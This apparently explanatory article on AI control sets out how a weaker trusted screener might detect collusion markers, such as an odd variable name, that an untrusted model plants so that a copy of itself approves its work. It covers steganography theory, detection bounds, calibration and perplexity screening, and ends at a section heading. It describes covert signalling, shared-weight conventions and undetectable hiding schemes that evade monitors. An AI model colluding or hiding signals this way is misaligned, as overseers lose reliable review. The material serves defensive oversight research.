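# Detecting planted collusion markers with a weaker trusted model

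## What a planted marker is and who looks for it

A planted collusion marker is a small feature, such as an odd variable name, that an AI model puts in its output to signal to another AI model how to judge that output. The idea comes from AI control, the branch of AI safety research on getting useful work out of models that people do not trust. In one common arrangement, a second model reads the first one's work and approves or rejects it. If the second model colludes with the first, it can use the marker to decide when to approve, and the people who rely on its verdicts see only an ordinary approval.

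The *sender* is the untrusted model that writes the output and may plant a marker. The *intended reader* is the untrusted model that judges the output and may act on the marker. The *screener* searches the outputs for markers. It is a weaker model that people trust not to collude, or a tool built on such a model. Screening is difficult because both untrusted models are more capable than the screener.

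### The prisoners' problem

In 1984 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices in separate prison cells. They may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters, and the warden reads every one and passes only those that look harmless. To plan an escape, the prisoners have to hide the plan in letters he will pass. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) calls the prisoners Alice and Bob and the warden Willie. In its version, Willie puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he finds any encrypted message.

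*Steganography* is hiding a message so that nobody notices it exists. Willie's task is *steganalysis*, detecting that a hidden message is present, and he can do this without reading the message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes steganalysis of text as a yes-or-no classifier that scores each text and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. A screener can work the same way, without learning what a marker means.

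According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story as cover to get academics to work on a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as where the missiles were. Each country worried that a sensor it hosted might be secretly transmitting more than the agreement allowed. The overseer of an untrusted model has a similar worry, because he wants to use the model's output but cannot be sure that the visible content is all it conveys.

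The sender corresponds to the prisoner who writes, the intended reader to the prisoner who receives, and the screener to the warden. One of the mismatches in this analogy helps the overseer. The warden sees only the letters, whereas the intended reader works for the overseer, who has a record of every verdict. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) builds on this point. It argues that hidden content is useful to the colluders only if it changes what the receiver does, so it replaces the prisoners and warden with a Receiver who can use the hidden information, a Sentinel who cannot, and an Auditor who compares the two.

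Cryptographers usually assume that the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only a secret key, and Anderson and Petitcolas carry that assumption over to steganography. A screener is at a further disadvantage because it normally starts with neither the method nor the key, and isn't told whether to check names, spacing or wording.

### Why the reader may be a copy of the sender

If a developer's most capable model writes the code, that model may be the only one that can follow all of it, as a checker must. The developer therefore has a second copy of the model review the first copy's work. The two copies run separately but share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves).

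This is convenient, but it is also the reason for suspicion. Simmons's prisoners needed a secret that they already shared. Two copies of a model share all their training, so they might arrive at the same convention without communicating. In 2025 researchers reported that isolated copies of one model sometimes settled on the same non-obvious signal, though with a low success rate. Copies might also have a motive to collude. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of AI monitors that judge their own work leniently, cites the hypothesis that a model might not report a malicious action when it infers that another copy of itself took it.

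A copy can also be lenient without a marker or a plan. In tests of AI judges on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about eight percent of the bias. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined tables of which model chose which model's text and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it.

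If a model often approves work by another copy of itself, familiar style may be enough to explain it, so an overseer can't conclude from the approvals alone that the copies are colluding. A marker would show up more narrowly, as a verdict that depends on one particular feature of the output.

### Why the screener is weaker

To collude, a model has to recognise a signal, work out what to do in response, do it, and avoid giving itself away when people test it. If tests indicate that a model cannot do this, people have a reason to rely on it that does not depend on its good intentions. A *trusted model* is one that people judge too weak, or otherwise too unlikely, to collude. The main case here is a model trusted largely because it is weak.

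The screener is called "trusted" because a weaker model is unlikely to join the collusion, not because its judgement is good. Its weakness also means it will miss some markers. How much it misses depends on the *capability gap*, which is how much more able the sender and intended reader are than the screener on some stated measure.

The weak model searches for markers but does not review the code, because reviewing is expected to be harder. A model reviewing a change to a payment system has to understand payments, the surrounding code and the ways the change could go wrong. It can notice a peculiar variable name with only a fair idea of what programmers usually call such variables. The case for a weak screener rests on the hope that markers are often this easy to spot. Some will not be, since a sufficiently ordinary feature can serve as a signal without standing out to a reader.

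### One bit against a long message

Unlike an escape plan, which takes many words, a marker needs to carry only one *bit*, a yes or no on whether the reader should approve the output regardless of its merits.

Hidden channels this small date from the start of the subject. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, begins with a scheme in which every message has two possible encrypted forms. Both decrypt to the same text, so an inspector who decrypts the message finds what he expected. The receiver also checks which form arrived, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons used this scheme as his simplest illustration, then showed that the hidden channel in digital signatures (numbers attached to a message that prove who sent it) could carry as much information as the open one.

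Later research has mostly focused on channels that carry more than a marker's single bit. Yan and colleagues sort modern methods of hiding messages in text by their main aims, one of which is efficiency, including how many bits a text can hold. They count low capacity as a drawback of the older methods, which edit an existing text, and list limited capacity among the field's open challenges. One method in their survey hides at least one bit in every character, so a text of 2,000 characters holds at least 2,000 bits.

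This difference matters a great deal for detection. A method that hides thousands of bits has to influence choices throughout the text, and if each choice leaves even a slight trace, a detector can add the traces up. (Some newer methods keep the word probabilities exactly the same, so they leave no such traces.) A marker may change only a single word. Most steganalysis results come from texts that hide many bits, so a high detection rate there is weak evidence that the same detector would find a marker.

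The same goes for defences that reduce the capacity of the hidden channel. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing cut the capacity of the hiding schemes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A marker needs only one bit, so it can still fit in a channel that is too small for planning an escape.

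In Denamganaï's own experiment, AI agents trade in a simulated market. In some runs, the researcher gives two of the sellers a private code, which one uses to tell the other either to keep its price or to lower it through the wording of a message. Each message carries one hidden bit, about as much as a marker does, and the other agents see only an ordinary remark about the market.

### Naming, formatting and phrasing

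Markers differ in the part of the output that carries them. The three examples that follow are invented and harmless.

A *naming marker* is a label that the sender was free to choose, such as the name of a variable, function or file. Suppose a firm has a strong model write small changes to its web shop's software. A second copy of the model reviews each submission, and the approved ones go live. A much weaker model, the screener, also reads each submission. Most submissions that add up the prices in an order store the result in a variable called `total`, `subtotal` or `sum`. In one submission, the variable is called `heron`. The name doesn't affect how the program runs, and the second copy approves the change.

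A *formatting marker* is placed in the layout of a text. A model that writes weekly reports might leave two blank lines before the last paragraph instead of its usual one. People have hidden information in layout too. Anderson and Petitcolas report that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks from her cabinet, apparently had the word processors programmed to encode their identity in the spacing between words so that she could trace disloyal ministers.

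A *phrasing marker* uses word choice or sentence structure as the signal. For example, the note with a submission might read "all tests pass, weather permitting", where the model normally writes "all tests pass".

These kinds correspond loosely to older categories. Yan and colleagues separate methods that alter spacing, character encoding or fonts from methods that swap single words and methods that rewrite whole sentences. They note that the first group is fragile, because copying, converting or normalising a text can remove the changes. An overseer can therefore remove many formatting markers by passing every submission through the same automatic formatter before the reviewer sees it. Markers in wording are harder to remove, because there is no single standard way to say that the tests passed that a tool could convert every version to.

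A feature is a marker only if the sender planted it to tell a particular reader how to judge the output. Being odd is not enough to make `heron`, the two blank lines or the remark about the weather a marker. Models produce odd names for many reasons, and `heron` would be perfectly normal in a program that records bird sightings. The screener in the web shop can establish that the name is strange for its surroundings, but nobody can tell from the text of the submission alone whether the name had anything to do with the approval.

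### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

The screener needs a number for how strange a name is, and a language model can supply one. A *language model* is a program that works on text in small pieces called *tokens*, which come from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can also score text that something else wrote by looking up the probability it would have given to the actual token at each position.

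The *surprisal* of a token is −log₂ p bits, where p is that probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

Take the line of code `heron = 0`, which creates the variable and sets it to zero. Assume that it consists of three tokens (a real model might split the name into several) and that the screener gives them these invented probabilities:

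| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| `heron` | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| `=` | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| `0` | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The surprisals add up to 12 bits, an average of 4 bits per token. The *perplexity* of a text is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so the perplexity of this line is 2⁴ = 16. This means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

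If the name is `total` instead, and the screener gives it a probability of 1/16, its surprisal is 4 bits. With the other two tokens unchanged, the sum falls to 6 bits and the average to 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. The two lines differ almost entirely in one token, whose surprisal changes by 6 bits, but perplexity averages that difference over the whole text.

Both numbers depend on the model scoring the text and on the context. The sender might have given `heron` a much higher probability than the screener did, or a lower one. In the program about bird sightings, the same screener might assign the name 3 bits instead of 10.

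## Statistical limits on detecting a marker

Surprisal measures how odd a name like `heron` is. An overseer also needs to know how often innocent outputs are just as odd, because that determines how odd a feature must be before a flag on it is good evidence of a marker. This is a problem in hypothesis testing, where the overseer uses the output to decide whether it came from the distribution of unmarked outputs or the distribution of marked ones. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) credits the cryptographer Christian Cachin with introducing this view of the warden's task in 1998.

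### The total variation bound

Let P be the distribution of unmarked outputs and M the distribution of marked ones. Any screener flags some set A of possible outputs and passes the rest. Its *false-positive rate* is P(A), the chance that an unmarked output falls in A, and its *true-positive rate* is M(A), the chance that a marked output does.

The *total variation distance* between P and M, written TV, is the largest gap between M(A) and P(A) that any set A can produce. The screener's own set can't produce more than the largest gap, so M(A) − P(A) ≤ TV, and therefore

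true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies this bound to groups of AI agents that coordinate in secret. It works the same way for a single submission to the web shop. Suppose the sender signals through its choice among three ordinary names, which occur in these invented proportions:

| Name | Unmarked outputs | Marked outputs |
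|---|---|---|
| `total` | 50% | 40% |
| `subtotal` | 30% | 30% |
| `sum` | 20% | 30% |

Only `sum` is more common in marked outputs, so flagging every `sum` gives the largest gap between the share of marked outputs caught and the share of unmarked outputs wrongly flagged. These shares are 30% and 20%, and the gap of 10 percentage points is the total variation distance. Random flagging has a gap of zero because it flags both kinds of output at the same rate, so no screener that sees only the name can beat it by more than 10 points.

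A screener often does much worse than the bound. With false positives limited to 1%, the bound allows a true-positive rate of 11%. The best available rule flags one `sum` in twenty at random and catches only 1.5% of marked outputs, because a `sum` is only 1.5 times as likely in a marked output as in an unmarked one.

The bound depends only on the two distributions, so the capability gap does not affect it. A more capable screener may get closer to the bound, but it cannot exceed it if it sees only the outputs.

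### Cachin's definition of security

Cachin measured the difference between the two distributions by *relative entropy*, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / M(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. For each output, the logarithm records how much likelier it is without a marker than with one, and the formula averages this over unmarked outputs. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. With natural logarithms it is in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

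*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives Cachin's definition, under which a hiding scheme is ε-secure if D(P‖M) is less than ε and perfectly secure if it is zero. The definition assumes that the sender, the receiver and the warden all know P, which a screener does not initially know.

*Pinsker's inequality* connects relative entropy to the bound. With D in nats, it is

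TV ≤ √(D/2),

so the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus √(D/2). For the three names in the web shop, D is about 0.030 nats. The square root gives a ceiling of about 12 points, slightly above the true distance of 10. Ghanem works the inequality in the other direction. To keep every possible test within 5 points of chance, the colluders need only hold D to 0.005 nats per decision, which is a very small statistical trace.

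Ghanem also argues that below some rate of hidden communication, no test does usefully better than chance, because sending less usually disturbs the distribution less. A marker carries one bit per output, which is a low rate. But he has not yet measured the threshold, and he labels the figures in his result tables as placeholders.

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that detection is hard when D is small, but not that it is easy when D is large. Suppose honest senders use the name `tally` in one output in a million and a colluding sender never does. D is then infinite because the formula divides by zero, although the missing name changes the total variation distance by no more than one in a million. An overseer can therefore use relative entropy to show that a marker is too hard to detect, but has to look at actual detection rates to show that it is detectable. Relative entropy has the practical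 advantage of adding up over independent outputs, so pooling many outputs can reveal a marker that a single output would not.

### Rare markers and the cost of searching

In the example with three names, `sum` also appears in a fifth of innocent submissions, so a colluding reviewer that takes it to mean "approve" will approve those too, whatever their quality. Let q be the share of innocent outputs that contain the marker's feature by accident. The marker is useful to the reviewer only if q is small. With q at 20%, the reviewer passes many faulty submissions without helping the collusion, and people soon notice that it reviews poorly. These accidental approvals hardly matter if q is one in 10,000.

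A small q makes the marker more useful to the reader, but also easier to detect for a screener that knows what to look for. If the sender always signals with `heron`, a screener that flags every output containing `heron` catches all the marked outputs and has a false-positive rate of q. Its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by 1 − q, which is close to the maximum of 1 when q is small.

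Usually, though, the screener is not informed and has to search. Suppose it checks a million candidate features, such as names, spacings and turns of phrase. If each occurs in one innocent output in a million, independently of the others, about 63% of innocent outputs contain at least one, so it is normal for an output to have a one-in-a-million feature somewhere.

To hold false alarms to 1% for the whole search, the screener can divide that 1% equally among the million candidates. Each candidate is then allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in 100 million. At that rate, a single output is conclusive only if it contains a feature with q below one in 100 million, which is about 26.6 bits of surprise. About 20 of those bits are needed because there are a million candidates, and the other 6.6 because of the 1% limit. Doubling the number of candidates raises the requirement by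 one bit.

The name `heron` had a surprisal of 10 bits, or a probability of one in 1,024. If its q is also one in 1,024, the name is rare enough to act on when somebody has told the screener to watch for it, because the threshold for a single known feature is only 6.6 bits. If the screener is searching a list of candidates instead, the name is rare enough only when the list has about ten candidates or fewer.

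This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the candidates never occur together. If they often do, dividing the budget equally is stricter than necessary. The screener can also divide the budget unequally. Suppose it gives half of the 1% to the 100 features it rates most likely to be markers. Each of these then needs about 14.3 bits instead of 26.6, while the remaining features need 27.6, so a wrong guess about where markers would appear raises the requirement by only one bit. If people supply the guess, a weak screener can benefit as much as a strong one.

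An overseer also cannot check a threshold of one in 100 million by counting, because seeing a feature that rare even a few times would take hundreds of millions of clean outputs. The screener has to take the probability from a language model instead, and a weak model's estimate of such a rare event may be off by a large factor.

### When the sender and reader share a secret rule

The trade-off holds because the marker is a fixed feature, equally rare for the screener and the reader. This changes if the sender and the reader share a secret rule that decides, case by case, which of several ordinary choices counts as the signal. The reader can check whether an output fits the rule, and innocent outputs seldom fit it by accident, so q is small for the reader. The screener doesn't know the rule and sees only ordinary choices, each occurring about as often as it does in innocent outputs. Simmons's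 messages with two encrypted forms were an early example, since the inspector had no reason to find either form strange.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines when a scheme for hiding messages is safe from a warden with limited computing power. The warden may first draw as many samples of innocent communication as it likes. It then gets access to a second source, which is either the hiding scheme, running with a secret key that the warden lacks, or more innocent communication of the same length. The warden may choose the messages to be hidden, and at the end it guesses which source it had.

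The warden's *advantage* is the gap between its true-positive rate (how often it answers "hidden" when the source is the hiding scheme) and its false-positive rate (how often it does so when the source is innocent). Total variation distance is the largest such gap over all possible tests, whereas Hopper and colleagues consider only tests that stay within a given running time and number of queries. A scheme counts as secret if the largest gap over those limited tests is no larger than a chosen small number. Under this definition, a scheme can be secret from a weak screener but not from a strong one.

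Hopper and colleagues proved that such schemes exist if there are *one-way functions*, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography assumes that these functions exist. In the later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed that one-way functions and the ability to sample from the innocent channel are both necessary.

The 2002 proof also requires the innocent channel to be somewhat unpredictable. In each block of communication, even the most likely content must have a probability below one half. A sender cannot hide anything in output that leaves it no choice, which is a statistical reason to favor automatic formatters and strict naming rules.

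The proof also assumes that the sender can draw independent samples from the channel at will. The paper warns that a person may be unable to do this and that a real warden would exploit that limitation. The limitation helps a warden less when the sender is an AI, because a language model can produce any number of independent continuations of the same text.

How easily a marker can be detected also depends on how well the hider knows the innocent distribution. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of that field, reports that nobody knows this distribution perfectly for digital images, so every hiding scheme in practice leaves some trace. But a language model's probabilities are explicit, so a scheme can match the innocent distribution exactly if the innocent channel is the model's own writing.

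*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) presents a scheme that preserves the model's distribution. In such schemes, the hidden message and a shared key together determine the next token, yet each token still appears with exactly the probability that the model gave it. The relative entropy is therefore zero at every step, and the bound limits the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate.

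They tested the claim by generating 5,000 pairs of texts from each of three language models, with a hidden message in one text of each pair, and training three classifiers to tell the two apart. Across the nine combinations of model and classifier, accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Chance alone can account for that spread on test sets of one or two thousand texts. Three human judges did no better, at 46.6% to 50.6%. Perplexity did not help either. With GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the median was 82.79 for texts with a message and 81.05 for ordinary ones, but with another of the models, the texts with a message had the lower median.

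Earlier schemes left traces, and the bound limits how detectable they are. Yan and Murawaki measured an average divergence of 0.00195 bits per token with GPT-2 for a scheme based on arithmetic coding, a compression technique. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 0.195 bits, so by Pinsker's inequality a detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 26 percentage points. If a scheme has zero divergence, the total stays at zero for text of any length.

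The experiment left out one clue that a detector might use, which is where a text ends. The two texts in each pair had the same length, whereas in actual use the scheme stops writing once it has sent the whole message. The colluders also face practical obstacles. The receiver may split the text into tokens differently from the sender and so misread it, and according to Yan and colleagues, no method yet combines unchanged probabilities, error-free reading and low compute requirements. These are engineering problems, and an overseer would be unwise to count on them lasting.

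For the web shop, a more important restriction is that the scheme is a separate program that picks the language model's tokens. The shop's sender only produces probabilities, and the overseer's software draws the tokens. To get the same result, the model would have to follow a secret rule while writing normally, without controlling the random draws. In April 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* described current models' steganographic abilities as only nascent. The zero-divergence schemes prove that some markers would be undetectable from the text alone, but they are not evidence that any model can produce one unaided.

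### Whether shared weights can be the secret

*Public Key Steganography*, which builds on Hopper and colleagues' model, notes that in purely information-theoretic models, two parties cannot hide messages securely unless they share a secret. Two copies of a model have no agreed key, but they share weights that the screener, a different model, lacks, and those weights could serve as the secret.

This could be enough, because each copy can compute anything the other computes from a text, so both can use a rule that depends on their weights. The experiments with isolated copies also give some support, since the copies did settle on the same signal, though seldom.

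*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reports a related experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained to write its reasoning in a cipher, and other models were asked to recover a secret from it. The trained model had a smaller advantage over versions of GPT-4.1 without this training than over versions of the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family could apparently read part of the cipher, perhaps because they shared tendencies. The paper also gives stricter guardrails in the newer models as a possible explanation for the difference.

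That evidence is indirect, since the cipher was conspicuous and came from deliberate training. It could also help detection, because if models of one family can partly read each other's codes, a smaller model from the sender's own family may be a better screener than an equally capable model from another family.

The weights also differ from a key in that the developer has them, while a key works because the warden does not have it. The overseer can run more copies of the model, and each will contain whatever rule the first two share. The old assumption is that the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only the key. Under that assumption, the weights are closer to the method.

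An overseer who has the weights may still be unable to find the rule among billions of numbers. Under Hopper and colleagues' definition, the weights would still work as a secret if no computationally feasible procedure could extract the rule. Nobody has shown this, and the proofs for distribution-preserving schemes do not carry over, because they depend on a random key and on a generator whose numbers nobody can distinguish from random ones. A convention that two copies share through their training has no such guarantee and will probably favour some visible forms over others. Shared weights may well hide a convention from a weak screener that has only the text, but they hide it much less well from an overseer who can show altered outputs to further copies and record the verdicts.

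### Setting the threshold

For markers that leave a trace, the screener gives each output a score, such as the surprisal of its strangest feature, and flags the output if the score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the overseer can score a collection of clean outputs. Ghanem sets his threshold so that only a share α of the clean scores exceed it, where α is the false-positive rate he is willing to accept.

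The number of clean outputs limits how low the false-positive rate α can be. Suppose the overseer has n clean outputs and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. If a new clean output comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1. The chance that it ranks first, and so triggers a false alarm, is 1/(n + 1). A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 clean outputs.

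With exactly 999 clean outputs, the false-positive rate is 0.1% only on average across the collections the overseer might have drawn. If a collection happens to lack high scores, the threshold will be too low. There is about a 14% chance that the true rate is above 0.2%. With 9,999 clean outputs, the overseer can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which gives the same average rate but reduces that chance to about 0.5%.

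Calibration also removes the need to check a probability of one in 100 million. If each output's score is the surprisal of its strangest feature, the clean scores already account for the whole search. A 1% false-positive rate over a million candidates then requires at least 99 clean outputs. The screener's probabilities no longer have to be accurate, as long as they rank features sensibly. The marker is no easier to find, because it must still be stranger than the strangest feature of nearly every clean output.

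The false alarm rate measured on clean outputs applies only if new outputs resemble them. If the overseer calibrates on code for a web shop and then screens a program about bird sightings, the words for birds will set off alarms far more often than 1% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of work helps, but each threshold needs its own collection of clean outputs.

### When marked outputs are scarce

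Even a correct false-positive rate can mislead readers about how likely a flagged output is to be marked. Suppose the screener reads 100,000 outputs, of which 10 are marked, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 70%. It flags 7 of the marked outputs and about 1,000 of the unmarked ones, so about one in 144 flagged outputs is marked.

By the total variation bound, even these rates are out of reach unless the marked and unmarked distributions are at least 69 points apart. And the picture improves only when the false-positive rate falls a long way:

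| False-positive rate | False flags | All flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,007 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | about 107 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 17 | 41% |

The table overstates the screener's performance because it keeps the true-positive rate at 70% throughout. A stricter threshold normally misses more markers.

The same calculation works in bits. Before any screening, the odds that an output is marked are 1 to 9,999. A flag from this screener is 70 times as likely on a marked output as on an unmarked one, so it multiplies the odds by 70, which is about 6 bits of evidence. Reaching even odds would take about 13.3 bits.

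Whether a thousand false flags are too many depends on how much work it takes to check each one. A person who spends five minutes on each of 1,007 flags needs about 84 hours to find seven marked outputs. False flags matter less if the next step is an automatic test of how the reader reacts that takes little compute, because the screener has already cut the number of outputs to test from 100,000 to about 1,000. At these rates, a flag justifies a second look at an output but is far too weak to support an accusation.

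### Where clean outputs come from

Cachin's warden knows the distribution of innocent messages, and Hopper and colleagues' warden can sample it freely. An overseer has to collect innocent outputs, and the natural source is the suspected model itself, because no other model writes the same way. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* calls this circular, since collecting innocent text requires already knowing which text is innocent, which is what the screener was supposed to determine. The paper is about the written reasoning of language models, but the same difficulty applies to code.

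OpenAI's o3 model produced a passage of strangely worded reasoning that may be a harmless by-product of training or an attempt to encode something. Without a reference distribution for o3, even wording this obviously odd is not enough to tell which.

The choice of threshold determines how much damage a few marked outputs do to a supposedly clean collection. If 10 outputs in 100,000 are marked, a random collection of 999 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one. When the threshold is the highest score in the collection, a single marked output raises it to the marker's own level, and the screener then passes every other output with the same marker. A threshold at the tenth-highest of 9,999 scores is much safer, because it would take ten marked outputs to raise it that far and the collection will contain one on average. The overseer can therefore tolerate a sender that marks rarely. If the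 sender marks a large share of its outputs, the marker looks normal, and a larger collection does not help.

One substitute is to have the trusted model do the same tasks and use its outputs as the reference. These outputs contain no markers if the trust is justified, but they come from a different writer. Yan and Murawaki use an inequality that shows the problem. The distance between the expected text and the marked text is at most the distance from the expected text to the sender's ordinary writing, plus the distance from that ordinary writing to the sender's marked writing. When the reference comes from a weaker model, the first distance can be large and the second tiny. The screener then mostly detects that the sender is a different and better programmer. Using human-written code as the reference has the same drawback.

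Outputs that the sender produced when no other model would review them are closer in style, and a marker would have served no purpose in them. To use them, the overseer has to assume that the sender knew there would be no reviewer, and that it writes in much the same way with or without one.

Paraphrasing is another way to make a clean version. Anthropic, an AI developer, has reported using it to check its models' reasoning for hidden content. The company has another model paraphrase the reasoning, then trains one model on the original and one on the paraphrases. It treats a difference in their performance as a sign that the original contained something hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* points out that this test can mislead in both directions. Some hidden content survives paraphrasing, so the two models may perform alike even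 though both texts contain it. The paraphrase may also drop legitimate reasoning steps, which produces a difference even when nothing was hidden.

An overseer can also test for a marker without a separate reference. One test Ghanem proposes shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real pairing of agents with outcomes stands out from the shuffled ones, so the suspect data serve as their own comparison. The comparison of Receiver and Sentinel in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* also needs no reference and can in principle expose even a perfectly secure marker.

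## Perplexity screening of a single output

To apply a false-positive rate, the overseer needs a score for each output. Perplexity screening computes this score from a language model's probabilities. It needs no examples of markers, so it is a natural first method to try on the web shop's submissions. It has worked well on texts that carry long hidden messages, but poorly on long files that contain only a few odd tokens.

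### From tokens to a score

The screener runs its language model over the output and converts each token's probability into a surprisal. It then combines the surprisals into one score and flags the output if the score exceeds a threshold that the overseer set using clean outputs.

One run of the model produces all 400 probabilities, so the method takes little compute. The overseer can improve the probabilities by placing the task description before the file, so that the model assigns a higher probability to birds' names in a program about bird sightings.

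Most of the difficulty is in combining the surprisals into a score. The scores below all use the same list of surprisals but differ greatly in what they can detect.

### Why the average misses a short marker

Perplexity is based on the average surprisal. Suppose the 400 tokens average 2 bits, which gives a perplexity of 4.00. If the sender replaces one 2-bit token with a marker with a surprisal of 14 bits, the total rises from 800 to 812 bits and the average to 2.03, so the perplexity becomes about 4.08.

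Average surprisal varies more between ordinary files than the marker changes it. If the surprisals of single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 3 bits, the average over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.15 bits, five times the marker's effect of 0.03 bits. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the screener would catch only about 1.7% of the marked files. Real files also differ in subject and style, which makes the marker even harder to detect.

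The average is a much better score when a hidden message affects the whole text. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *Linguistic steganography detection based on perplexity*, tested it on NICETEXT, a program that hides messages in text it generates. Their detector's accuracy exceeded 99% on passages longer than 400 bytes (about 70 English words) and 85% on single sentences. Longer passages help when the hidden message affects the wording throughout, but when there is only a single marker, each additional word reduces its effect on the average.

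In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021), researchers trained a language model on film reviews and used it to write texts with hidden messages at several rates, such as one bit per word. They compared 1,000 of these texts at each rate with 1,000 ordinary reviews. The average perplexity at each word position differed clearly between the two groups, and a threshold on the perplexity of the whole text could separate most of them.

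The same study shows that the scoring model needs to have learned what ordinary text looks like. The two groups had indistinguishable perplexities under a network with random weights, but markedly different ones under a network of the same design trained on 10,000 ordinary reviews.

Like most steganalysis results, these come from texts that hide many bits, so they provide little evidence about markers. Both experiments also compared program-generated text with ordinary text, so the detectors may have succeeded partly by recognising machine writing. The web shop's screener can't rely on that difference, because the same model writes both the marked and the unmarked submissions.

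In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) ran a closer test, checking whether perplexity could find altered training files that can corrupt a code-completion model. About 2% of all files were altered, and each altered file contained a few randomised tokens. They scored the files with a clean model of 350 million parameters (adjustable weights), which is roughly in the position of a trusted screener.

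When Rubel and colleagues flagged the 2% of files with the highest perplexity, they caught at most 3.18% of the altered ones. Flagging at random would have caught 2%. To catch 80%, they had to flag at least 48% of all files. In a collection of 10,000 files with 200 altered, flagging 200 would catch at most about six altered files, and catching 160 would require flagging at least 4,800. Rubel and colleagues say the method failed because their files were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, so a few random tokens barely changed the average.

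Shorter pieces of code do not solve the problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, scored code snippets with a simple model that predicts each token from the few before it. As a group, snippets with a planted token or statement had higher perplexity than clean ones, and a whole statement raised it more than a single token did. But the scores of planted and clean snippets overlapped so much that the researchers found it difficult to set a threshold between them.

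### The maximum and the sliding window

The simplest fix is to score a file by its highest surprisal instead of its average. The 14-bit marker then gives the file a score of 14, however many ordinary tokens surround it.

How useful this is depends on how often ordinary tokens score as high as the marker. Suppose one ordinary token in 5,000 has a surprisal of at least 14 bits. About 8% of unmarked files with 400 tokens then contain one, so a screener with its threshold at 14 bits catches every file with this marker at a false-positive rate of 8%. In files of 4,000 tokens, the false-positive rate rises to 55%. Using the maximum surprisal avoids the dilution that averaging would cause, but a longer file is more likely to contain an ordinary token above the threshold, so the overseer needs separate thresholds for different lengths.

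The maximum token surprisal can also miss a name that the model splits into pieces. If `heron` becomes `her` and `on`, with surprisals of 6 and 4 bits, neither piece stands out. Surprisals of successive tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole sequence, so the screener should sum the surprisals of each name's pieces and then take the maximum over names.

Rubel and colleagues tried a score of this type, the largest jump in surprisal between consecutive tokens in a file. They computed it with a model that had trained on the altered files, so the fixed words around the random tokens should have been very predictable and the random tokens should have formed a peak. Yet few of the top-scoring files were altered, and catching 80% of the altered files would have required flagging more than half of all files. Ordinary code probably has many such jumps, since a predictable bracket or equals sign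 often comes just before a name that the programmer was free to choose.

Some markers spread over several tokens, none of them very unusual on its own. Suppose an unusual turn of phrase takes up eight tokens at 7 bits each, in a 400-token file where the other tokens average 2 bits. The highest token score may be no higher than in an ordinary file, and the average rises only to 2.1 bits.

A *sliding window* suits this case. The screener averages the surprisals of tokens 1 to 8, then 2 to 9, and so on to the end of the file, and keeps the highest average. The window that covers the phrase averages 7 bits, which is nearly five standard deviations above the usual 2 bits, given the spread assumed earlier.

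However, the window's length has to match the marker's. If a window of eight tokens contains the single 14-bit marker and seven ordinary tokens, it averages 3.5 bits, and many of the 393 windows in an unmarked file would score as high. The screener can use several window sizes along with the maximum, but the scores then have to share the false-positive rate. If four scores share it equally, each needs 2 more bits of evidence, by the same reasoning as for a list of candidate features.

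### Deleting one word at a time

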